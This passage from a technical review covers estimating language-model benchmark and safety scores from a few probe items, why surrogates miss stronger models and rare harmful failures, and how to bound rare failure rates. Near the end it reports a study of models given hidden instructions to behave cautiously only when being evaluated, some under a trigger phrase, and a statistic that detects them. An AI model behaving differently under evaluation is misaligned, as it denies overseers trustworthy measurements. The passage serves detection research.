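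The low-rank method introduces some bias because three components can't represent every real difference between categories, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample. Across random samples of 20% of the votes, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated mathematics score was 0.199 for the separate fits and 0.151 for the low-rank method. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so the low-rank method is more accurate here if its bias is below √(0.199² − 0.151²), or about 0.13.

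The benefit grew as the number of votes fell. The results below are averaged over four quantities, such as a model's score or its chance of beating another model, and coverage is for 95% intervals.

| Votes used | Standard deviation, separate fits | Standard deviation, low-rank | Coverage, separate fits | Coverage, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,230 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| 8,115 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 95.6% | 95.2% |
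| 4,058 | 0.379 | 0.252 | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 1,623 | 2.245 | 0.408 | 94.7% | 91.5% |

Li and colleagues measured coverage against estimates from the full dataset, which includes the votes in each sample. Coverage of the true scores may therefore be somewhat lower, especially for the largest samples. Every model also had votes in the table, so the intervals account for the limited number of votes but not for the risk that a new model will behave differently.

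The low coverage with 1,623 votes probably comes mostly from having too little data for the variance formula to work well. Bias would instead make coverage fall as votes increase, because more votes shrink the variance but leave the bias from a fixed rank unchanged, so the interval narrows around a slightly wrong value. A team that collects more data should therefore test whether a higher rank predicts better than the one that suited the smaller sample.

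## Predicting models stronger than, or unlike, those in the data

Most of the errors reported so far are for target models that resemble the source models. But developers usually test a new model because they expect it to beat earlier ones. The source models for a new frontier model are nearly always weaker than the target, because a team can't run a stronger model until someone has trained it. Researchers building an emulator of a simulator can avoid this problem by running the simulator at the additional settings they need.

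### Eleven methods and two sets of source models

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used 19 benchmarks, each with item results from 83 to 448 models. Eighteen test language models, and the other, ImageNet, tests image classification. Each method estimated a target model's average over the whole benchmark from at most 50 of that model's results.

The researchers divided the models in two ways. In the first split, a random 75% were source models and the rest were targets, so the two groups were alike. In the second, they ranked the models by their full scores on the benchmark, used the weakest half as source models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

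Three of the 11 methods are new here. Lasso is a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so it chooses the items as well as the weights. Joint optimisation uses gradient descent to choose the items and weights together. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) corrects a surrogate's predictions using its errors on the probes. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

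| Method | Sources and targets alike | Weakest half predicts top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random-sample average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, predicting every item | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge regression after a random search | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Joint optimisation | 3.0 | 8.2 |
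| PCA matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Nine of the ten other methods had a lower average error than the random sample when sources and targets were alike, but only AIPW did when the targets were stronger. The random-sample average has about the same error in both columns because it doesn't use the source models. Ridge regression after a random search had the lowest error in the first split, but in the second its error was almost three times the random sample's, and it was worse than the random sample on all 19 benchmarks.

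The second split is harder than most practical cases. A new model is often only slightly better than the best source model, so the loss of prediction accuracy may be smaller. In a separate ImageNet test, Zhang and colleagues used only source models with accuracy below 80%. Ridge regression still beat the random sample for targets similar to those models, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80%.

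### Why regression underestimates stronger models

A surrogate can't learn anything about an item on which all the source models get the same result. If they all fail it, the surrogate predicts that every target will fail it too. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and every source model fails the same 300. If a stronger target passes 150 of those 300, its predicted score will be 15 points too low, even if the surrogate is right about the other 700 items.

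Probing some of the 300 items doesn't help. A random set of 50 probes would include about 15 of them, and the target would pass seven or eight. Those passes are the clearest evidence that the target is stronger, but ridge regression gives the items a weight of zero because their columns are constant among the source models.

On multiple-choice tests, source models rarely all fail the same item, because weak models sometimes guess correctly. Weak models' correct answers on hard items are mostly luck, so the surrogate treats these items as nearly unrelated to ability. A stronger model may pass most of them, and the components may not capture that pattern.

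Regression also pulls its predictions towards the source models' average. For example, suppose the source models' scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the average of 50 random probes has a standard error of 7 points. The best linear prediction from the probe average multiplies its distance from 40 by

10² / (10² + 7²) ≈ 0.67

If a target's true score and probe average are both 45, the prediction is 43.4, which is 1.6 points too low. If both are 70, the prediction is 60, which is 10 points too low.

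This discount is correct for targets that resemble the source models, because an unusually high probe average is then often partly luck, but it is wrong for a target that really is far above them. The same pull gives the predictions of mRMR with quadratic kernel ridge regression a slight S shape when plotted against the true scores, even when sources and targets are alike. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using mRMR's subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, since such a model might pass or fail every probe.

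More probes would reduce the pull in this example. With 200 probes, the standard error is about 3.5 points, the multiplier rises to 0.89 and the error for the target at 70 falls to about 3 points. But when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of probes from 50 to 200, the error of ridge regression after a random search fell only from 12.8 to 11.1 points. The relationship between probes and full score therefore seems to differ for stronger models, and noise in the probes is probably not the main problem.

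### Low rank is not the main cause

PCA matrix completion and p-IRT are both low-rank surrogates, but their errors on stronger models were 14.9 and 5.1 points respectively. One difference is that p-IRT can give a target a higher ability than any source model and still convert it into a sensible probability. For example, on an item with α = 1 and β = 3, the best source model, with an ability of 1, has a 12% chance of passing, while a target with an ability of 4 has a 73% chance. This works only if the chance of passing the item depends on ability in the same way for strong models as for weak ones.

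The methods also differ in how they find the target's coefficients. p-IRT chooses the abilities that best fit the target's answers, without pulling them towards the source average. The PCA method starts from the column means and fills in the missing results over repeated rounds, as Soft-Impute does. If 50 of 1,000 results are known and a component affects all items about equally, each round moves its coefficient only about 5% of the remaining distance towards the value that best fits the probes, so 20 rounds cover about 64% of the original distance.

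The method stops when the values barely change or it reaches a maximum number of rounds, so some of its 14.9-point error may come from stopping too early. The least-squares fit described earlier would avoid this problem because it finds the coefficients directly from the probes. But it would still have no component for a pattern that appears only in stronger models.

### The same test with 30 source models

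Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test with only 30 source models, using 10% of the items from the larger leaderboard's seven benchmarks. They again predicted the top 30% of models, drawing the source models from either the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap between them and the targets, or the weakest half. The table shows average errors in points and Kendall's τ for the rankings.

| Method | Error, alike | Error, weakest 70% | Error, weakest half | τ, alike | τ, weakest half |
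|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, quadratic kernel ridge | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 | 0.835 | 0.511 |
| Random search, quadratic kernel ridge | 1.86 | 7.59 | 10.38 | 0.800 | 0.595 |
| gp-IRT | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 0.796 | 0.731 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 3.77 | 7.52 | 9.04 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| Random-sample average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 0.770 | 0.767 |

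Closing the gap between sources and targets reduced the error of mRMR with kernel ridge by only three points. With source models from the weakest half, it also put 24% of target pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the random-sample average. A surrogate that underestimated every strong model by the same amount would still rank them correctly, so its errors must vary between models.

AIPW has a small advantage over the random sample here, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all four measures that Bowyer and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence for AIPW, which had the lower error on 18 of their 19 benchmarks when the target models were stronger than the source models.

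### Models that are different but not stronger

A new model can also be unlike the source models without being better than them. To test predictions for such models, Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time from six of the benchmarks. The five families were Qwen, with almost 60 models, and Google, IBM Granite, Llama and 01.AI, with about 20 each. The 30 source models came from the remaining families and covered the full range of scores.

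This made little difference to mRMR with kernel ridge, whose average error was 1.52 points when sources and targets were alike and 1.50 on the held-out families. The error of gp-IRT rose from 1.83 to 2.08 points, and that of the anchor-point weighted mean from 3.40 to 4.23. For kernel ridge, whether a target was stronger than the source models therefore mattered far more than whether it came from an unfamiliar family.

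However, developers of open models often use similar architectures and training data, so a held-out family may not be very unusual. The models within a family may also differ less in ability, and Bowyer and colleagues suggest this could explain why the methods performed more similarly in this test. We can't infer from this result how well a surrogate would predict a model trained in a new way.

Zhang and colleagues measured similarity directly. For a target and a source model, they calculate

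(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of items on which both pass or both fail, and c_exp is the share expected if their results were independent. They then average this over the source models. If the target passes 80% of the items and a source model passes 60%, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the two agree on 78% of items, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56)/0.44 = 0.5.

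For nearly every method except the random sample, less similar targets had larger errors. With ridge regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance, so similarity alone may be a poor predictor of the error for a particular model.

This measure also partly reflects differences in strength. In the example, the two models' scores differ by 20 points, so they can agree on at most 80% of items and their similarity can be at most 0.55. A much stronger target therefore counts as dissimilar even if it passes every item that the source model passes.

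### Correcting the surrogate with its errors on the probes

AIPW also uses a regression, but fits it to the target's own results. Each probe is one training example, with the source models' results on that item as inputs and the target's result as the output. The fitted regression then predicts the target's result on every other item. Ordinary ridge regression instead learns how probe results relate to the full score among the source models, and assumes that the target follows the same relationship.

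It then combines the predictions with the measured results. With n randomly chosen probes from N items, the estimate is

s̄ + (1 − n/N) × (p̄_rest − p̄_probes)

where s̄ is the target's average result on the probes, p̄_probes is the average prediction for those same items and p̄_rest is the average prediction for the others.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the target passes 80% of 50 random probes. The predictions average 0.78 on the probes and 0.74 on the other 950 items, which suggests that the probes were slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is

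0.80 + 0.95 × (0.74 − 0.78) = 0.762

or 76.2%. We can also see this as a correction to the surrogate. Its predictions average 0.742 over all 1,000 items. On the probes they were 0.02 too low on average, and adding that back gives 0.762.

This is why AIPW can work with a poor surrogate. If every prediction were 0.30 lower, both prediction averages would fall by 0.30 and the estimate would stay the same. If the errors vary between items, the average error on the probes is still a fair estimate of the average error elsewhere, because the probes are chosen at random. Fitting the regression to the same probes can introduce some bias, but it disappears as the number of probes grows. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent.

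The gain over the random sample depends on how well the surrogate predicts individual items. If it gives every item the same probability, p̄_rest equals p̄_probes and AIPW returns the plain average. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the target's results, AIPW can multiply the standard error by about

√(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.7 cuts the error by 29%, and one of 0.5 cuts it by 13%. With 50 probes, Zhang and colleagues measured average reductions of 30% when sources and targets were alike and 13% when the targets were stronger. AIPW avoids the large errors of regression on stronger models, but it isn't much more accurate than the random sample when the surrogate describes those models badly.

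The reductions fell to 12% and 2% with 200 probes, though AIPW kept a clear advantage on large benchmarks. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 items, AIPW with 50 probes had a lower average error than a random sample of 100 items. But the random sample was more accurate for the targets least similar to the source models.

AIPW is less accurate than mRMR with kernel ridge when the target resembles the source models. In the test with 30 source models, its error was 2.38 points, compared with 1.54. AIPW also needs randomly chosen probes, because the average error on the medium-difficulty items that mRMR selects may not represent the error on easy and hard ones.

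A team that isn't sure whether a target resembles its source models could choose probes at random and compare the target's average score on them with the regression's prediction. Suppose the target passes 80% of 50 random probes and a ridge regression predicts a full score of 62%. The standard error of the sample average is 5.7 points, so the estimates differ by about three standard errors. The team then has a strong reason to distrust the regression and can use AIPW instead without running more items.

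The correction works with item predictions from any surrogate, including a truncated SVD, but it corrects only the average score. It doesn't identify which items the surrogate predicted incorrectly, and it doesn't work for a benchmark that the target hasn't run.

### BenchPress on newly released models

BenchPress predicts scores on benchmarks that a new model hasn't been tested on. The date split described earlier tests it on 27 models as if each had just come out. These models were released after DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), up to and including GPT-5.1 (November 2025), and each has more than 20 known scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores for each model.

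| Known scores for the new model | Median error | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 15.57% |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 8.40% |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 5.02% |

These medians count the revealed scores as zero errors. For a model with 31 scores and errors that follow a bell curve, leaving out the zeros would give medians of about 9.5, 6.1 and 5.0 points. Five known scores therefore help a lot, but about half of the apparent improvement from five to ten comes from counting the revealed scores as zeros.

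Even the corrected errors are far below the 10 to 15 point errors of the regression and PCA methods on stronger models, although a median hides large misses and the two tests use different data. One likely reason is that BenchPress sets the target model's overall level using the average of its own standardised scores, without pulling that average towards the source models. Each known score also comes from a whole benchmark, so it is usually less noisy than the result on a single item.

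The test is also easier in some ways. Newer models don't always score higher, and developers released small models such as GPT-5 nano during the same period. Most targets had close predecessors. The source models for GPT-5.1, for example, could include GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. By contrast, the top 30% in the tests on stronger models had no source models at their level.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether recent source models help. They sorted the 84 models by release date, split them into thirds of 28, and predicted the newest third from either the oldest or the middle third, revealing three scores per target. The middle third gave more accurate predictions than the oldest, with the same number of source models. A team that can do only a few dozen full runs should therefore include the newest and strongest models it can get.

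### When strong models are easier to predict

As noted earlier, BenchPress predicts results more accurately for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones. This doesn't contradict the tests on stronger models, because those tests used targets stronger than every source model, whereas the BenchPress analysis kept all the other models in the matrix, including the target's closest competitors.

The five models with the highest coefficients on the general-capability component are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All five came out between February and April 2026. When BenchPress predicts the scores of one, it can learn from the other four. There may be fewer models similar to the weakest ones, such as Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because most models in the matrix are recent.

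The scale may also make prediction errors look smaller for strong models. An error of 0.3 on the logit scale is about 7 points for a score of 50% but about 2 points for a score of 90%. The gap is even larger in relative error, because the same error in points is a smaller share of a high score.

The two findings are compatible because a strong model can be easy to predict when the data contains similar models and hard to predict when it contains none. The BenchPress tests don't show how large the error would be without similar models. Measuring that error would require fitting BenchPress to the weaker models alone and then predicting the strongest ones.

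The test on new releases stops at GPT-5.1, which is more than a year old. The main matrix dates from May 2026 and the updated one from 26 August 2026, so neither can include the frontier models released in October and November 2026. Until someone adds those models' scores, predicting their results from this data may mean extrapolating beyond every source model.

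## Why good average agreement can hide rare failures

A surrogate can miss rare behaviour even when the target model closely resembles the source models. This matters most for safety tests, where a team often wants to know whether a model ever does something harmful, not how it behaves on average.

### Three kinds of rarity

A harmful answer can be rare because few benchmark items elicit it, because few models give it, or because a model gives it in only a few of many attempts at the same item.

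The first two often occur together. Suppose 30 source runs cover 10,000 items, and one run gives harmful answers to 20 items that the other 29 runs pass. Predicting "no harm" everywhere agrees with that run on 99.8% of items and finds none of the 20 harmful answers. (The surrogate in the earlier 1,000-item example had a milder version of this problem.)

An item that only one run fails contributes little to the total squared variation. With 30 runs, the 20 columns contribute about 0.97 each, or about 19 in total. If the other 9,980 items have an average pass-fail variance of 0.2, they contribute 9,980 × 30 × 0.2, or about 59,900. The harmful pattern is then about 0.03% of the total. A truncation that keeps 97% of the variation discards about 1,800, which is more than 90 times the harmful pattern's contribution.

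Truncation may preserve a small part of the failure pattern. With K components and m runs, the surrogate reconstructs a failure unique to one run as (K + 1)/m, on average across the runs in which it could occur. With five components and 30 runs, that average is 0.2, while the true value is 1. At 0.2, a team that flags values above 0.5 would miss all 20 failures, even in a run it used to fit the surrogate.

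The number of items and the number of runs have different effects. The next table shows how much of the total squared variation comes from the harmful answers, assuming all the other items have the same variance of 0.2.

| Items that draw a harmful answer | From 1 of 30 runs | From 15 of 30 runs | From all 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 3.9% | 24% | 0% |

If all 30 runs fail an item, the column mean is enough to predict that failure. If half of the runs fail it, the SVD may ignore the pattern, but the column mean of 0.5 still shows that the item is risky. A failure that affects 2,000 items in a single run is also fairly easy to find in a new target, because about 10 of 50 random probes would land on those items. If it affects only 20 items, 50 random probes have about a 90% chance of missing them all. The hardest failures to predict are therefore those that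 affect few items and few models.

Rescaling every column to the same variance helps only slightly, since 20 of 10,000 equally weighted columns still make up only 0.2% of the total variance. Recording harm in a separate table is more effective. The 20 harmful answers are then the only variation in that table, so the first component reproduces them exactly. But the team still has to probe some of those 20 items to learn whether a new target has the same weakness.

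In the third kind of rarity, the failures may not repeat. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering harmfully on each of 10,000 prompts. Two runs would each contain about ten harmful answers, almost certainly to different prompts. No surrogate could predict which prompts will get harmful answers, because every prompt has the same chance of getting one. If only one prompt has this 0.1% chance, a single run will almost always record a pass on it.

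Averaging repeated attempts reduces noise but can hide how failures are distributed. A model with an average accuracy of 90% across 100 prompt templates might score 90% with each template, or 100% with 90 templates and zero with the other ten. Chin and colleagues therefore also test methods that predict a cell's whole distribution. In one example from their step-count data, the true distribution had two peaks, because the participant mostly sat still but sometimes moved. One method recovered both peaks, while another recovered only the peak for sitting still. This is a single case and doesn't involve language models, but a surrogate that predicts only averages could not have found the second peak.

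### Average skill and skill on weather records

Weather forecasting provides better evidence on rare events than language-model testing does, because researchers can check forecasts against many thousands of record-breaking weather events. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Although they aren't low-rank surrogates, many are trained to minimise average squared error, which is similar to the total squared error that SVD truncation minimises. Rare events have little influence on either measure.

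*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Across all 2020 forecasts over land, two of the AI models beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three beat it on wind. But on the year's 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, HRES had lower errors than all three at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

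Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, ran a similar comparison for 2022 and also counted false alarms.

| Model | Average temperature accuracy after day 1 | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (AI) | Best | 73% | 29% |
| GraphCast (AI) | Second | 70% | 50% |
| HRES (physics-based) | Third | 47% | 65% |
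| Pangu-Weather (AI) | Usually worst | 82% | 50% |

The model with the best average accuracy missed almost three quarters of the heat records. HRES missed fewer, partly because it forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora forecast 60% fewer. HRES does better on a score that covers only the records that happened, which leaves out false alarms. The AI models generally do better on another score that Biegert and colleagues tried, which penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

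They also found that the four models had roughly the same amount of information about records and differed mainly in calibration. Low recall may therefore mean only that the cut-off is too high. A team whose surrogate flags too few failures should try a lower cut-off before concluding that the surrogate has no information about them.

Forecasting a single value can also make a model look worse on extremes than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 36 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 36.6 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, a model that gives this forecast won't predict a record, even if it has learned the 10% risk correctly.

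In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For two AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of its problem was also calibration. These results are another strong reason for a surrogate to predict probabilities.

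Even a score designed for extremes can hide poor predictions of the events themselves. In *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), an AI ensemble called WeatherNext 2 scored 20.8% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records two days ahead. The score also counts cases where no record occurred, and these produced about 99% of the improvement. On the records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 3.1% worse. For the 28 most extreme cases, they were 17.9% worse, although the overall score was 60.9% better. For cold records, all four AI ensembles in the study did better than the physics-based ensemble on the most extreme cases.

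Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single-value forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking of models on temperature records could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the truth. For a language model, the equivalent of that dataset is the grader that decides which answers are harmful. A surrogate fitted to one grader's labels may therefore predict badly when a team uses another grader.

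*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and concludes that AI models are competitive on ordinary extremes but that physics-based models are still better on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the studies cover such events, and almost all of those test single-value forecasts, which probably explains why the review's conclusion differs from the newer ensemble results.

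Results for climate emulators are mixed too. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) describes an emulator that generally matches its simulator's highest extremes well, but its bias grows at higher quantiles because rarer events provide less training signal. The emulator predicts monthly averages, which are easier because averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports that an emulator run for 10,560 simulated years produced extremes outside the range of its training data. A model trained on ordinary cases can therefore predict more extreme ones, but a team can't assume that it predicts them at the right frequency.

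### Whether safety scores follow general capability

BenchPress gives some evidence that safety scores don't simply rise and fall with general capability, so a surrogate fitted mostly to capability tests may predict them poorly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list its safety column among the five benchmarks with the weakest entries in the general-capability component. The column's correlation with its closest neighbour is 0.62, so a linear prediction from that neighbour would explain only about 38% of the variance in safety scores.

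This is only one safety benchmark. The other four benchmarks in the bottom five test document reading, factual grounding, very hard mathematics and long contexts, so safety is not the only area with a weak link to general capability.

BenchPress's median error is also a poor guide to rare harm. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians partly because the errors have a long tail of large misses, and partly because a few scores near zero would inflate the average percentage error. For harmful behaviour, the scores near zero are often the important ones. If the predicted harm rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.4%, the error is only 0.3 points, but a team that relied on the prediction would expect only a quarter of the harmful answers that users actually receive.

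Studies of many safety benchmarks find that their correlation with general capability depends on what they measure. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), scores on about half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability and training compute. Correlations with capability were high for truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks, low for bias and resistance to adaptive attacks, and significantly negative for sycophancy and weaponisation risk.

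In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Model rankings often correlated only weakly between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. On capability benchmarks, rankings were often as similar between different abilities as within one.

A safety score can also be easy to predict because it measures something other than safety. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. A surrogate might predict it accurately from reasoning scores and still give little information about bias.

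In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. The researchers interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of context-dependent harm. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A single overall safety coefficient can't describe a model that is good at refusing harmful requests but bad at answering harmless ones.

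Agent benchmarks seem to have even less in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited agent-safety benchmarks using 18 models and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. A statistical test for the number of shared factors found none, so a low-rank surrogate may have no shared pattern to use. With only 18 models, though, the test could easily miss a weak pattern.

Correlations with capability can also come almost entirely from differences between model averages and between language averages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general knowledge correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate, so attacks tended to succeed less often where models knew more. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Knowing that a model is unusually capable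 in one language would therefore barely help predict how well it resists attacks in that language.

Safety scores are more predictable when the probes come from the safety tests themselves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could recover the full scores on several of their benchmarks from about ten items per benchmark, chosen to suit the model under test. A team should therefore include safety items among its probes and fit separate components for them. But these are still average scores, and the method can miss new failures because it leaves out items on which all the source models got the same result. A new model may be the first to fail an item that they all passed.

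### When rare failures are predictable

Many models can fail on the same few benchmark items. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that their AI weather models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. Language models also share much of their training data, so the failures of earlier models may be a good guide to where the next one will fail.

A team can check for known failures without a surrogate. In the 10,000-item example, it could list every item that any source model has answered harmfully and run the whole list on each new target. Running these 20 items finds the weakness if the target shares it, whereas 50 random probes would probably miss it. The list can't reveal a failure that no source model has shown.

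In one example from the review by Messori and colleagues, an AI model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones struggled to forecast the most severe storms. In another, two AI models forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the region's maximum in the training data. Researchers attribute this to similar storms from other regions in that data. By analogy, a surrogate might predict a failure that is new to one family of models if it has already appeared in another family, but it is unlikely to predict one that is new to all of them.

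Large residuals, the differences between measured results and the surrogate's predictions, can also be useful warnings. If many strong models fail an item that weaker models pass, the residuals on that item will be large, and its answer key is worth checking for errors. If one model has large residuals on many items, the model itself may be unusual.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a person-fit statistic called l_z to find such models. Let p_i be the probability that the item-response model gives to the actual result on item i. Then

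l = Σ ln p_i

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of four easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of four hard ones. If it passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, the log-likelihood l is 8 × ln 0.9, or −0.84. The expected value of l is −2.60 and its standard deviation is 1.86, so the standardized value l_z is 0.9, which is unremarkable. If the model fails the easy items and passes the hard ones, its pass rate is still 50%, but l falls to −18.4 and l_z to −8.5.

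The researchers tested the statistic on models with a hidden instruction to behave very cautiously because they were being evaluated. In some cases the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of these selective cases. A team with 30 ordinary runs would therefore have about three false alarms. A model that is more cautious on every item can still give a consistent pattern of answers, and the researchers' method for detecting this uniform caution requires an earlier estimate of the model's ability.

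However, the target has residuals only for the items it has been run on, so a normal l_z on 50 probes doesn't rule out rare failures, such as a harmful answer, on other items. The team has every result for the source runs, so it can look there for small clusters of large residuals before it discards the later components.

### Measures that expose the tail

Consider again the prediction of "no harm" everywhere, and suppose that all 20 harmful answers are in a group of 100 items about one topic. An item's error is 1 if the run answers harmfully and 0 otherwise.

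| Measure | Result for the harmful run |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 99.8% |
| Error in the predicted harm rate | 0.2 points |
| 99th percentile of item error | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile of item error | 1 |
| Error in the harm rate of the worst item group | 20 points |
| Recall on harmful answers | 0% |

The 99th percentile of error does not show the problem because only 0.2% of the items have an error. A high quantile can reveal a rare behaviour only if the share of items above that quantile is smaller than the share that show the behaviour. Likewise, one bad run in 30 is 3.3% of the runs, so the 95th percentile of error across runs can look perfect. The team should therefore report the worst run as well.

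Recall on failures is the most direct measure, but flagging every item gives a recall of 100%, so a team should also report precision or the number of false alarms. The best cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to run an item unnecessarily. If missing a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, it makes sense to run every item with a predicted risk above 1%. Weather forecasts involve the same trade-off. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which the physics-based model was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the potential loss, and an AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive.

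Breaking errors down by item group can show where a surrogate fails, just as breaking them down by place showed that the emulator failed at the coldest forest sites when the yearly averages did not. The team should define the groups before looking at the errors, since otherwise it could always find one that looks bad by chance. Topic, language and type of harm are natural choices. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting results by how rare the events are. For a response matrix, the team could group items by whether none, one, a few or many of the source models fail them. Following Van Velthoven and colleagues, the team could also report how much of any improvement comes from items the target fails and how much from items it passes.

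These measures are reliable only if the test data contain enough failures. If a surrogate finds 10 of 20 harmful answers, its recall is 50%, but a 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70% even if the failures are independent, which they often aren't. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that neighbouring records may belong to the same heatwave. Similarly, 20 harmful answers may be responses to 20 wordings of one request, in which case the team has effectively tested the surrogate on a single failure.

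## Estimating rare behaviour directly

A surrogate can't learn to predict a failure that rarely appears in its source runs, so a team concerned about such a failure has to test the target model for it directly. Most of these tests will find no failure, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests the team ran.

### What zero observed failures prove

Suppose every answer has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

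p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Harmless answers, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can be expected to fail ten times over a million uses. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 300,000 answers without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating the rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value requires about 10 million samples.

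The limit applies only to the population the team sampled from. One clean run on 10,000 items limits that model's failure rate on similar items to 0.03%. Thirty clean source runs of that size contain 300,000 harmless answers, but they don't limit a 31st model's failure rate to 1 in 100,000, because the answers come from 30 other models. As a sample of 30 models, they are still consistent with up to 9.5% of similar models having the fault.

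Someone also has to notice the failure, which is harder if nobody expected it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions gave a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, almost seven times the 3/n limit.

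### Extreme value theory

Counting failures ignores how close the other tests came to failing. An engineer with 50 years of flood heights can estimate the height of a 200-year flood even if none has happened yet, because the largest floods on record show how quickly floods become rarer as their height increases. Extreme value theory is the mathematics behind such estimates.

Draw n independent values from one distribution, and let F(x) be the chance that a single value is at most x. The largest value is at most x only if all n are, so

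P(largest ≤ x) = F(x)^n

Take a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and write x as ln n + t. Then

P(largest ≤ ln n + t) = (1 − e^(−t)/n)^n ≈ exp(−e^(−t))

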